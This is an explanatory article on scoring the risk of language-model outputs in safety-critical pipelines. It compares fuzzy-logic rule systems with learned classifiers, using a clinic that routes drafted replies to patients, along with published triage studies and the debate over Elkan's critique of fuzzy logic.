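# Fuzzy-logic rules for scoring risk in safety-critical language-model pipelines, compared with learned classifiers

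## What a risk score decides in a language-model pipeline

A language-model pipeline is a chain of software steps around a large language model, a program that writes text in response to other text. In medicine, industry and other safety-critical settings, a wrong sentence can lead to injury, but having a person read every output would use up much of the time the model saves. The pipeline therefore needs a step that decides whether to release each output, check it again, pass it to a person or block it. The pipeline commonly bases this decision on a risk score, a single number computed from signals. Signals are measurable properties of the output or its context, such as the share of the output's claims that its sources do not support.

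A hand-written scorer computes the risk score from rules that experts wrote. In a fuzzy-logic scorer, a term such as "high" can apply to a signal partly, and a curve called a membership function sets the degree. A learned scorer computes the score using parameters fitted to examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

### One draft, from the model to the patient

A clinic might use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner asks whether to stop taking it before having a tooth removed. The model reads the question and the patient's record and drafts a reply containing five factual claims. Before the reply is sent, the pipeline measures two signals on the draft.

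The first, *h*, measures how serious an error would be in this kind of message, from 0 to 10. The clinic can look it up in its doctors' table, where directions to the car park score low and advice about blood thinners scores high. The second, *u*, is the share of the draft's claims that the patient's record does not support, from 0 to 1. A checking program splits the draft into claims and looks for each one in the record. If two of five claims are unsupported, *u* is 0.4.

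The scorer uses *h* and *u* to compute a risk score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds determine what happens to the draft message. If the score is below 0.35, the pipeline sends the draft. If it is at least 0.35 but below 0.65, the draft gets a second check, for instance from another model that compares it with the record. If it is 0.65 or higher, the draft goes to a clinician, who can approve, correct or discard it.

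Neither signal establishes whether the draft is wrong. An unsupported claim may be true, because records have gaps, and a supported one may rest on an entry that is years out of date. The score helps decide where to focus attention before anyone knows whether the draft is wrong.

### Severity and probability

Risk has two components, how severe a harm would be and how likely it is, and their product is the expected harm. A scorer that does not separate the two will send the wrong drafts to the clinician. Suppose a message about parking has a 20% chance of being wrong and an error would cause 1 unit of harm, while a message about a blood thinner has a 1% chance of being wrong and an error would cause 500 units. The expected harms are 0.2 and 5, so the blood thinner message carries 25 times the risk even though it is far less likely to contain an error.

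In the clinic, *h* stands for severity and *u* is evidence about the probability of harm. A *u* of 0.4 does not mean that a draft has a 40% chance of hurting someone.

Clinicians who write guidance on language models often start with how severe an error could be. In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) sort tasks into three tiers by the harm an error could do, whether the resulting decision is reversible, and how much clinical judgement the output needs. Drafting a discharge summary falls in the lowest tier. Drug dosing, ventilator settings and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) fall in the highest, which they would keep out of routine use. Whether an output is acceptable can therefore depend on the tier. The tiers come from discussion among six authors, who describe the framework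 as a source of hypotheses and have not tested it on patients.

Errors also differ in severity. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, put 50 written cases to six commercial models three times each and had two urologists rate every error. Of 900 responses, 111 contained a clinically relevant error. The urologists judged 27 of those minor, 56 major and 28 dangerous, meaning that the advice could cause delay, injury or unsafe self-treatment. A scorer that estimated only the chance of an error would treat all 111 alike, although a clinic should worry most about the 28 dangerous ones.

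### Two ways to be wrong

A miss is a harmful output that the pipeline releases, and a false alarm is a harmless output that it stops. For a given scorer, lowering the threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Even a useless scorer can eliminate one kind of error. Half of the urology cases needed immediate emergency care, and Cai and colleagues point out that a rule of always sending the patient to the emergency department would have missed none of them. The rule would also have sent all 25 patients who did not need to go.

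Medicine has long counted these two errors as under-triage (advising less urgent care than the patient needs) and over-triage (advising more). When a model drafts the advice, the risk score is meant to stop under-triaged replies, and any that the pipeline sends are misses.

Such replies are not rare. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. Three physicians had determined the right level of urgency beforehand. Among the cases with one correct answer, 33 of 64 responses to emergencies told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. For non-urgent cases, 83 of 128 responses recommended more care than necessary, mostly a scheduled appointment, and none sent the patient to an emergency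 department.

The 52% figure comes from 64 responses to two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In both, the danger lies in how the patient's condition is likely to progress. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The service under-triaged none of 128 responses on four textbook emergencies, including stroke, so 52% is not a general rate for emergencies.

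The asthma replies also matter for the choice of signals. In its explanation, the model named the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, then gave reasons to dismiss it. A checker that compared the reply with the record would have found the claim about carbon dioxide supported. The error was in the conclusion, which *u* does not measure, so such a draft could have gone to a clinician only if *h* was high.

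Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) found lower rates in a broader test, reported in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026, they put 150 respiratory questions to three chatbots, and physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Model | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, high-risk questions |
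|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% |

All three did worse on the questions where an error would do the most harm. Their answers also varied between attempts. When the team asked each question again in a new conversation, the clinical content of the answer stayed consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. A clinic therefore cannot approve a type of question once and accept every later answer without checking it, so the pipeline has to score each draft.

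The intended reader can also affect how a model triages. Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, gave ChatGPT the same 24 urgent cases with different instructions. It under-triaged 10 of them when told to answer a patient and 3 when told to assist an orthopaedic surgeon. With only 24 cases, the size of that gap is very uncertain, but the higher count in answers to patients is a concern for a clinic whose assistant writes to them.

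Miss rates also depend on how a miss is defined. In the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% across studies, and the lowest figure may be partly due to a definition that counted only under-triage likely to cause harm. Anyone who labels drafts for a learned scorer, or sets thresholds for a hand-written one, has to define a miss first.

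### Why most alarms are false

The test sets above contain a far higher share of emergencies than a clinic's inbox does. Xiao and colleagues deliberately made a third of their questions high-risk, and half of the urology cases were emergencies. Harmful drafts should be much scarcer in routine use, so a larger share of alarms should be false.

Suppose the clinic's assistant writes 100,000 drafts, of which 100 would harm a patient. The scorer stops 95% of the harmful drafts and wrongly stops only 2% of the rest.

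| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Released | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, or 4.5%. The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *b* is the base rate (the share of all drafts that are harmful), *s* the share of harmful drafts that the scorer stops and *f* the share of harmless drafts that it stops, then the share of alarms that are real is

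*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* at 0.001, the term for harmless drafts is much larger than the term for harmful ones. Raising *s* from 95% to 99% lifts the share of alarms that are real only to 4.7%. Halving *f* to 1% instead lifts it to 8.7%. If 1,000 of the drafts were harmful instead of 100, the original scorer would reach 32%.

The share of emergency referrals that are correct depends on how common emergencies are, so a figure from a balanced test does not apply where emergencies are rare. In the urology study, ChatGPT sent every emergency to the emergency department and wrongly sent 4% of the other cases there, so 75 of its 78 emergency referrals were correct. At the same two rates, if one case in a thousand were an emergency, about 2.4% of its emergency referrals would be correct.

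The scorer is still useful. It stops 95 of the 100 harmful drafts, and a clinician who reads only the stopped drafts reads 2% of the total. At an assumed three minutes per draft, reviewing 2,093 alarms takes about 105 hours, or 66 minutes for each harmful draft found. A clinician who finds nothing wrong in 21 of every 22 drafts may start reading faster and miss some of the harmful ones. If the clinician recognises only 80% of the harmful drafts that the scorer stops, the pipeline stops only 76 of the original 100, however well the scorer performed in testing.

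False alarms can also do harm, because they take reviewers' time away from other patients. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that over-triage in emergency departments diverts scarce resources and can add to crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes.

The middle route is meant to relieve this pressure. Suppose all 2,093 stopped drafts first went through an automatic second check that cleared 90% of the harmless ones and kept 95% of the harmful ones. About 290 would remain for the clinician, and 31% of those would be harmful. The second check would also clear five harmful drafts that the first scorer had stopped, and the gain depends on it not making the same mistakes as the first scorer.

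### When a score is a probability

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of harm. For example, about 20% of the drafts that score 0.2 should turn out to be harmful. Calibration is separate from ranking. A scorer can rank every harmful draft above every harmless one and still produce scores that don't match observed frequencies. Halving all the scores of a calibrated scorer makes it miscalibrated but leaves the ranking unchanged.

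For routing alone, it is enough that the scores rank outputs well by risk and the thresholds are well placed. Calibration matters when someone derives the threshold from costs. If a review costs *c*, a miss costs *L*, and review reliably catches the error, then reviewing has a lower expected cost than not reviewing when the probability of harm exceeds *c*/*L*. If a miss costs 500 times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.002.

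The clinic's thresholds look absurd beside that figure if they are read as probabilities. A pipeline that sent everything below 0.35 would release some messages with about a one-in-three chance of harming the patient. The base-rate example also counts against reading the thresholds this way. If its 2,093 alarms were the drafts that scored 0.35 or more, a calibrated score would require at least 35% of them to be harmful, but only 4.5% are. The clinic's 0.35 is a position on a scale, and somebody has to justify it by examining the drafts that score above and below it.

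Clinical writers sometimes use "calibrated" more loosely. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the service's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, "not calibrated to clinical risk". For one patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case gave only symptoms and in none of 16 when the case also included normal laboratory results. Across the wider set of cases, it appeared more reliably for patients with no method in mind than for patients who had one. This is a ranking error, which rescaling a score cannot fix.

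### Routing by stage in Utah

In a Utah pilot, a regulator and the company Nolla Health agreed on how physicians would review prescriptions issued by an AI system. The company's app issues first prescriptions for acne to adults without an office visit. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's own description, two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second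 and a weekly sample in the third.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the company lasts twelve months, requires the company to follow its safety protocol, and states that it does not endorse the technology.

For most prescriptions, the route depends on the stage of the pilot, not on the individual case. The designers dealt with severity in advance by limiting the system to preapproved treatments, offering no oral drugs and excluding severe acne. These limits are a reasonable substitute for a risk score when every output is of one narrow, low-stakes type. The clinic's assistant lacks that uniformity, since it may write about parking and blood thinners within the same minute.

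To move up a stage, the company must show 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and obtain the state's written approval. The agreement target is just below the 96% the company already reports from earlier use, and it counts all disagreements equally. The company could also meet the adverse-event condition by chance if these events are rare. If one patient in a thousand had one, the chance of seeing none would be 90% among the first 100 patients and 61% among the first 500.

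## Degrees of membership, and why they are not probabilities

The clinic's doctors agree that advice about blood thinners is high-consequence and that directions to the car park are not. They would find it harder to name the exact value of *h* at which "high" begins, and any cutoff would put some nearly identical messages in different categories.

Medical scoring systems have the same difficulty. *Practice guidelines and clinical risk assessment models* (Sepehrvand, Ghaderi Pakdel and colleagues, 2011) describes it in the Caprini model, which adds up points to estimate a patient's risk of blood clots. Patients aged 41 to 60 get one point for age, and patients aged 61 to 74 get two. A 61-year-old therefore gets the same age score as a 74-year-old but a higher one than a 59-year-old. Several studies have linked the total score to clots within 60 days of discharge, which gives the cut-offs some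 support, but a scale can predict well across many patients and still give different scores to similar patients on either side of a boundary.

### Fuzzy sets and their curves

In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) proposed sets to which things can partly belong. A membership function μ defines a fuzzy set over a range of values *X* by giving each value *x* in *X* a degree of membership μ(*x*) between 0 (not in the set) and 1 (fully in the set). An ordinary set is the special case in which μ takes only the values 0 and 1.

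One of Zadeh's examples is the set of numbers "much greater than 1". He gives 5 a degree of 0.01, 10 a degree of 0.2, 100 a degree of 0.95 and 500 a degree of 1. He calls such a description "precise, albeit subjective". It assigns an exact degree to every number, but another person could reasonably choose different degrees.

Designers often build these curves from straight lines. A triangular function rises from 0 at *a* to 1 at *b* and falls back to 0 at *c*:

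μ(*x*) = max(0, min((*x* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*), (*c* − *x*)/(*c* − *b*))).

Here min takes the smallest of the numbers in its brackets and max the largest. A trapezoidal function has a flat top, from *b* to *c*, and reaches 0 again at *d*:

μ(*x*) = max(0, min((*x* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*), 1, (*d* − *x*)/(*d* − *c*))).

A triangle suits a term such as "medium", which fits one value best. For "high", designers usually use a trapezoid without the falling side, because membership should not decrease as the value rises.

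The clinic draws two curves of this kind. "High consequence" rises from 0 at *h* = 2 to 1 at *h* = 6, so between those points its degree is (*h* − 2)/4. "High unsupported share" rises from 0 at *u* = 0.1 to 1 at *u* = 0.5, so between those points its degree is (*u* − 0.1)/0.4. For both signals, the degree of "low" is one minus the degree of "high". Suppose a new draft has *h* = 5 and makes ten claims, three of them unsupported.

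| Signal | Value | Degree of "high" | Degree of "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence, *h* | 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Unsupported share, *u* | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Zadeh also defined "and" as the smaller of two degrees and "or" as the larger, so "high consequence and high unsupported share" fits this draft to degree 0.5.

With these curves, a small change in a signal makes only a small change in its degree. Raising *h* from 5 to 5.1 raises the degree of "high" from 0.75 to 0.775. The route still changes abruptly. A draft that scores 0.649 gets a second check, while one that scores 0.651 goes to a clinician. Zadeh suggested a similar arrangement for getting a definite answer from a fuzzy set. A thing belongs if its degree is above an upper level, does not belong if its degree is below a lower level, and has indeterminate status in between. The clinic's second check handles drafts in that middle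 band.

### Where the curves come from

A designer can ask a doctor for the largest *h* that is definitely not high and the smallest that definitely is, then draw a straight line from degree 0 at the first to degree 1 at the second. Answers of 2 and 6 would produce the clinic's curve. The designer can also ask for a direct rating ("how well does 'high' describe a 5, from 0 to 1?"), or have the doctor compare pairs of messages and say which better fits "high". If the designer polls a group instead, and 15 of 20 doctors say that a 5 is high, its degree is 0.75.

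These methods measure different things. A rating records how well one doctor thinks a word fits. In a poll, every doctor might have a sharp cut-off in mind, and the gradual curve would come entirely from their disagreement. The poll's 0.75 is also the probability that a doctor picked at random from the group would call a 5 high, not the probability that a patient comes to harm.

In the 1980s the psychologists Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and their colleagues measured membership functions for words such as "likely" and "doubtful" by asking people to judge how well each word described chances shown on a spinner. The functions varied widely between people, but each person's were stable. Those words describe chance rather than clinical consequence, so people may differ more or less over clinical terms.

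If a second doctor put the ends of "high consequence" at 3 and 8, the draft with *h* = 5 would be high to degree 0.4 instead of 0.75. Averaging the two gives 0.575, which neither doctor endorsed. It is more useful to run a sample of drafts through each doctor's curves and count how many change route. If few do, the disagreement hardly matters.

### Partly harmful or possibly very harmful

A membership degree expresses the vagueness of a word that has no sharp boundary, whereas a probability expresses someone's uncertainty about a fact.

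Draft A tells a patient to stop using a pain-relief gel two days early. Readers all agree that the result will be two days of mild soreness, but they may still hesitate over whether to call the draft harmful. A doctor might say that "harmful" fits the draft to degree 0.5.

Draft B tells a patient to stop a blood thinner for several days. Suppose this is harmless for most patients but would cause a serious clot in any patient with a mechanical heart valve. The record does not show whether this patient has one, and half of the patients with similar records do, so the probability of harm is 0.5.

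A phone call would move the probability for draft B to 0 or 1. No further fact would settle whether draft A counts as harmful, because the clinic already knows all the facts. The drafts also differ in expected harm. If the soreness counts as 1 unit of harm and the clot as 500, draft A does 1 unit of harm and draft B does an expected 250. A pipeline that stored 0.5 for both and routed them the same way would make a serious mistake.

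The arithmetic of fuzzy sets also suits draft A but not draft B. *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1994) attacked the foundations of the field, and the journal printed replies from more than twenty researchers beside it. In one reply, Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel imagine a man whose plane has crashed in a remote place. If "he is alive" has degree 0.5, then "he is dead" also has degree 0.5, and taking the smaller of the two makes "he is both dead and alive" half true. The same calculation makes it half true that draft B is both harmful and harmless, which is absurd. The result is acceptable for draft A, since people do say that mild soreness is in a way harmful and in a way not.

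Writers on fuzzy systems often blur this distinction. Sepehrvand and colleagues explain that everyone has "swollen legs" to some degree, which is a point about vagueness, but then refer to fuzzy logic's "probabilistic approach". In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, which is about software that rates ethical risk using expert-written rules, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) count both vagueness and incomplete knowledge as "fuzziness". In *All Modern AI Needs Is Intuitionistic Fuzzy*, Kreinovich, Kosheleva and colleagues (2026) treat the degree as confidence in a statement, but note a weakness in this reading. If the arguments for a statement are twice as strong as those against, its degree is 2/3, whether the evidence is overwhelming or just three weak hints.

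### Why a fuzzy threshold implies no error rate

A threshold on a calibrated probability limits how often the pipeline errs. If the clinic released only drafts with a calibrated probability of harm below 0.002, on average fewer than 2 in 1,000 released drafts would be harmful. A threshold on a fuzzy score sets no such limit, because a membership function isn't based on how often drafts are harmful. Zadeh described the notion of a fuzzy set as "completely nonstatistical in nature".

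Suppose, for simplicity, that the clinic's score were the degree to which *u* is high. A draft with *u* = 0.3 scores 0.5 and gets a second check. If the doctors decide that "high" should reach 1 at *u* = 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same draft scores 0.33 and the pipeline releases it, even though its chance of harming the patient has not changed.

The chance of harm can also change while the score stays the same. Suppose 4% of the drafts scoring 0.5 are harmful, and this figure falls to 1% after the clinic installs a better language model. The score still describes those drafts as well as before, because their unsupported share is the same, but a probability of 4% would now be wrong. The clinic therefore has to re-examine the drafts on either side of its thresholds whenever the model or the patients change.

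### The case that probability is enough

Some statisticians and computer scientists have argued that fuzzy degrees are unnecessary because probability already serves the same purpose. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave a well-known version of this argument in the 1980s. It assumes that a person can express uncertainty about a statement as a number, that the number receives a score once the truth is known, and that scores for several statements add up. It also assumes that nobody should choose numbers if other numbers would score better whatever the truth is. From these premises and some technical conditions, Lindley proved that the numbers must be probabilities or convertible into probabilities by a fixed formula. Fuzzy degrees combined by min and max do not generally meet this requirement.

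DeSilva and Attikiouzel rely on a result by the physicist Richard Cox, who derived the rules of probability from conditions that any consistent degrees of belief should satisfy. They also cite the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman and conclude that a program meant to draw inferences as people do must have the basic equations of probability built into it.

In their reply to Elkan, Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets accept much of this when it concerns uncertainty. They agree that no formula can compute the uncertainty of every compound statement from the uncertainties of its parts. If two events have probabilities 0.75 and 0.5, the probability of both lies anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5, depending on how the events are related, and taking the minimum always gives the top of that range.

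They reject the assumption that a membership degree measures uncertainty. Lindley's argument requires statements that eventually turn out true or false, as "This patient will have a clot" does but "a consequence of 5 is high" does not. They argue that for statements like the second, the degree of a compound statement can depend on the degrees of its parts alone. Logicians call this property truth-functionality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* lists it among the principles that logics with more than two truth values share with classical logic.

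A defender of probability can answer that vagueness is uncertainty about words, so "high to degree 0.75" means that three quarters of doctors would say "high". This works for degrees that come from a poll, but it undermines the usual way of combining them, which is to take the smaller degree (min). If 15 of 20 doctors call the consequence high and 10 call the unsupported share high, between 5 and 10 of them call both high. Min gives the right answer only if the number is 10, and a team that applies it to poll results should at least know that it is assuming this.

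Dubois and Prade represent incomplete knowledge with a separate theory that gives a yes-or-no statement two numbers, its possibility and its necessity. If the clinic knew nothing about whether draft B was harmful, "harmful" and "harmless" would both have possibility 1 and necessity 0. If the clinic instead used a single probability, such as 0.5, a reader could not tell ignorance from a known even chance.

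Zadeh himself replied that probability is sound but incomplete. Suppose experts say that if *X* is small, *Z* is very likely to be large, and that if *X* is large, *Z* is not likely to be large. How likely is *Z* to be large when *X* is medium? Zadeh argued that conventional methods could not handle such vague conditions and probabilities. He also conceded that combining fuzzy probabilities can give results too unspecific to be informative.

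For the clinic, the two positions apply to different steps. The case for probability holds for whether a released draft harms a patient, because that is a matter of fact once the clinic has defined harm. Membership degrees are a reasonable way to record what the doctors mean when they describe *h* = 5 as high, but combining those degrees by rules does not produce a forecast of harm.

### Elkan's proof

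Elkan (1993), in a conference paper also called *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, claimed that a standard version of fuzzy logic collapses to ordinary logic with two truth values. The proof starts from four assumptions about the truth value *t* of any statements A and B:

1. *t*(A and B) = min(*t*(A), *t*(B)).
2. *t*(A or B) = max(*t*(A), *t*(B)).
3. *t*(not A) = 1 − *t*(A).
4. Logically equivalent statements have the same truth value.

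If "logically equivalent" has its classical meaning, "A or not A" should have a value of 1, because it is always true in classical logic. But by the other assumptions, its value is the larger of *t*(A) and 1 − *t*(A), which equals 1 only if *t*(A) is 0 or 1. For the clinic's draft, "the consequence is high or not high" has a value of 0.75.

Elkan used a less obvious pair of statements, "not (A and not B)" and "B, or neither A nor B". In classical logic, both mean "if A then B". Let *t*(A) be 0.2 and *t*(B) be 0.4. The first statement has the value max(0.8, 0.4) = 0.8, and the second has max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6. The values differ whenever *t*(A) < *t*(B) < 0.5, so assumption 4 rules out every such combination. Repeating the argument with A and B swapped or negated rules out all others except those where *t*(B) equals *t*(A) or 1 − *t*(A). If A is a plainly false statement, *t*(A) is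 0, so *t*(B) must be 0 or 1 for every statement B.

George Klir and Bo Yuan objected that the 1994 theorem assumes one equivalence while its proof uses eight. The proof works if the equivalence holds for every pair of statements, because the other seven then follow from it. More importantly, Zadeh and the group around Dubois both objected that fuzzy logic never included assumption 4 in its classical sense. Zadeh showed that Elkan's pair of statements implicitly contains "A or not A", a law that a logic with intermediate values has to give up. *On Elkan's theorems* (Bělohlávek and Klir, 2007) later gave simpler proofs to clarify what the theorems mean.

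These critics are right that the proof does not refute fuzzy logic. But it does show that when intermediate values are allowed, some familiar ways of rewriting a statement change its degree. Elkan made this point too, and argued that the remaining equivalences allow only restricted reasoning. Dubois and his co-authors answered that useful reasoning is still possible, and cited methods of inference and interpolation that work within those limits.

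Anyone who maintains a set of fuzzy rules needs to know that rewording a rule can change its result, even when the two wordings are equivalent in classical logic. For example, a draft message with *h* = 3.6 and *u* = 0.38 has a high consequence to degree 0.4 and a high unsupported share to degree 0.7. The condition "high consequence or high unsupported share" therefore holds to degree 0.7. An engineer might rewrite it as "high consequence, or low consequence and high unsupported share", which is equivalent in classical logic but here holds to degree max(0.4, min(0.6, 0.7)) = 0.6. If the degree served directly as the risk score, this edit would move the draft from a clinician to the automatic second check. Dyoub and Lisi use logical equivalences to put fuzzy rules into a standard form before they look for contradictions and gaps. Someone has to check in such a step that each equivalence also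 holds for min, max and one minus.

### Why fuzzy controllers work anyway

When Elkan wrote, manufacturers were already using fuzzy rules to steady camcorder images and control a car's automatic transmission, so he had to explain why a logic with doubtful foundations worked so well in machines. He attributed the controllers' success to four features that have little to do with fuzzy logic. The controllers have few rules, often under 20, no rule uses another rule's conclusion, and the rules link sensor readings directly to settings. Engineers also adjust the numbers repeatedly while watching how the machine behaves. Without long chains of reasoning, inconsistencies cannot build up, and tuning makes up for the arbitrary choice of min and max.

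Hamid Berenji, a NASA researcher, replied that the small number of rules is itself a benefit of fuzzy sets, because each fuzzy term covers a wide range of values and the controller interpolates between rules. He also pointed to controllers with several levels of rules, including one that flew a helicopter. The encyclopedia article *Fuzzy Logic* also attributes the smooth behaviour of fuzzy controllers to interpolation, and adds that their rules are easy to read. Elkan did not deny these advantages but thought other rule-based methods with adjustable numbers would share them.

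An older experiment supports the view that exact degrees may matter little. In another reply, B. Chandrasekaran describes how researchers made the uncertainty numbers attached to the rules of Mycin, an early medical expert system, much coarser. The program solved its test cases as well as before. Chandrasekaran attributes this to Mycin's medical knowledge, which was rich enough to settle each case almost regardless of how the program handled uncertainty.

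Elkan was more sceptical about expert systems, programs that do a specialist's reasoning. A search of databases covering more than 1.3 million papers found no deployed system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. Zadeh named Cadiag-2, a large medical diagnosis program, as a counterexample. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk calls the distinction between controllers and expert systems unfounded, but holds that supporters of fuzzy logic still need to give a positive reason for using it to model vagueness and uncertainty.

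Like a controller, the clinic's scorer has a few rules that feed directly into one score, but it gets much less feedback. An engineer tuning a transmission sees within seconds whether a change helped. The clinic may never learn that a draft it released harmed a patient, and harmful drafts are rare. Unless the clinic pays doctors to label drafts, it cannot count on tuning to correct a poor choice of curves.

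### Passing a probability through "low, medium, high"

Some designers convert a classifier's probability into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high", then apply identity rules, such as "if the probability is low, the risk is low". The result contains no information beyond the original probability, although it looks like a combination of learning and expert judgement.

Suppose the input is a probability *p*. Membership in "low" falls linearly from 1 at *p* = 0 to 0 at *p* = 0.5, "medium" is a triangle that peaks at 0.5 and reaches 0 at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, and "high" rises linearly from 0 at *p* = 0.5 to 1 at *p* = 1. The score is the average of the values 0 for low risk, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, weighted by the degrees of membership. A probability of 0.3 is low to degree 0.4 and medium to degree 0.6, so the score is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With these curves, the score always equals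 the input probability.

Other curves would change the scale, but the score *s* would still be some function *g*(*p*), so two drafts with the same *p* would always get the same *s*. If *g* is strictly increasing, the ranking stays the same and every threshold on *s* corresponds to a threshold on *p*. If *g* is flat in places, it gives the same score to drafts that the classifier had distinguished, and if it falls anywhere, it reverses the classifier's ranking of some drafts. A designer could therefore use *p* directly to produce any routing that *s* allows.

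*A hybrid machine learning and explainable AI framework for optimizing risk-based authentication* (Sasikumar and Nagarajan, 2026) presents a system of this kind for detecting stolen accounts. It allows a login, refuses it or asks for further proof of identity. The system averages the probabilities from three classifiers, then uses triangular functions and identity rules to turn the average into a risk level. The paper reports the results of adding each part, using 400,000 test logins from a synthetic dataset modelled on a Norwegian sign-on service.

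| Configuration | Accuracy | Allowed | Further proof | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 97.77% | – | – | – |
| Initial thresholds | 97.77% | 89,798 | 208,335 | 101,867 |
| Thresholds adjusted by clustering | 97.77% | 349,432 | 48,132 | 2,436 |
| Fuzzy rules | 97.77% | – | – | – |
| Tuned thresholds | 97.77% | 349,923 | 48,849 | 1,228 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, and the row for the fuzzy rules has no counts. The paper credits the fuzzy rules with "gradual risk transitions", but the system still has to choose one of three actions for each login. The large change in the counts came from moving the thresholds, which doesn't require fuzzy sets.

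A separate problem is that the tuning step rewards thresholds for reproducing the decisions the system made before tuning, regardless of whether an account had really been stolen. Leaving the thresholds unchanged would therefore earn a perfect score. Tiny changes to a threshold rarely alter any decision, so a gradient-based optimiser has almost no information about which way to adjust it. For all nine dataset sizes, the tuned thresholds were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, apart from one 0.2999, possibly because the optimiser started at those values and stayed there. The paper counts the drop in denials from 2,436 to 1,228 as an improvement, but does not report how many of the 1,208 logins no longer denied were attacks. Any attack that the system went on to allow would be a miss.

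Fuzzy terms for a single probability can still be useful labels, since a reviewer may find "medium" easier to act on than 0.43. The scorer needs another signal, such as *h*, to distinguish drafts with the same probability.

Kreinovich and colleagues propose a change that does add information. A classifier commonly computes one raw output for "yes" and another for "no", then applies a formula called softmax, which makes both positive and divides each by their sum. The results depend only on the ratio of the two positive values. The proposed change adds a constant *C* to the sum and treats *C*'s share as the degree of "don't know". With *C* = 1, positive values of 20 and 10 give 0.65 for "yes", 0.32 for "no" and 0.03 for "don't know", while values of 2 and 1 give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Ordinary softmax would give 2/3 and 1/3 in both cases. Kreinovich and colleagues offer no experiment showing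 that small raw outputs mark cases where a classifier has little evidence, so a clinic would have to test that on its own drafts.

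## How fuzzy rules turn signals into a score and a route

The clinic's membership functions give the draft two degrees, 0.75 for "high consequence" and 0.5 for "high unsupported share", but the pipeline needs a single score. A fuzzy inference system computes one from a rule base, a list of if-then rules such as "if the consequence is high and the unsupported share is high, then the risk is high". A rule's firing strength is the degree to which its conditions hold for the draft. Rules with higher firing strengths have more influence on the score.

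Most systems follow one of two designs. Takagi-Sugeno rules have a number or a formula after "then", while Mamdani rules have another fuzzy set, such as "high risk".

### Rules that conclude with a number

Takagi and Sugeno introduced their design in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control* (1985) and applied it to a water-cleaning process and a steelmaking converter. Each rule has fuzzy conditions and a linear formula as its conclusion. In the simplest version, called zero-order, the formula is just a constant. The score is the average of the conclusions *z*, weighted by the firing strengths *w*:

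score = (*w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ).

Suppose the clinic's doctors write four rules, one for each combination of low and high. The system computes each rule's firing strength by combining the degrees to which its two conditions hold, using an "and" operator, usually the minimum or the product. For the draft with *h* = 5 and three of ten claims unsupported, the two operators give these results.

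| Consequence | Unsupported share | Conclusion *z* | *w* with minimum | *w* with product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.25) | Low (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Low (0.25) | High (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| High (0.75) | Low (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| High (0.75) | High (0.5) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Sum of *w* | | | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.55** | **0.5875** |

With the minimum, the weighted conclusions add up to 0.825, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.55. Both scores lead to a second check. They differ even though the doctors' curves and conclusions are the same.

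*Foundations of Fuzzy Logic*, in MathWorks' documentation for the engineering software MATLAB, lists the requirements for an "and" operator. It must agree with ordinary "and" when the degrees are 0 or 1 and never fall when either degree rises, and the order and grouping of the conditions must not matter. The minimum and the product meet these requirements, as does a third standard choice, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, which adds the two degrees, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. The choice of operator can change the route, as it does if the checking program finds a fourth unsupported claim in the same draft.

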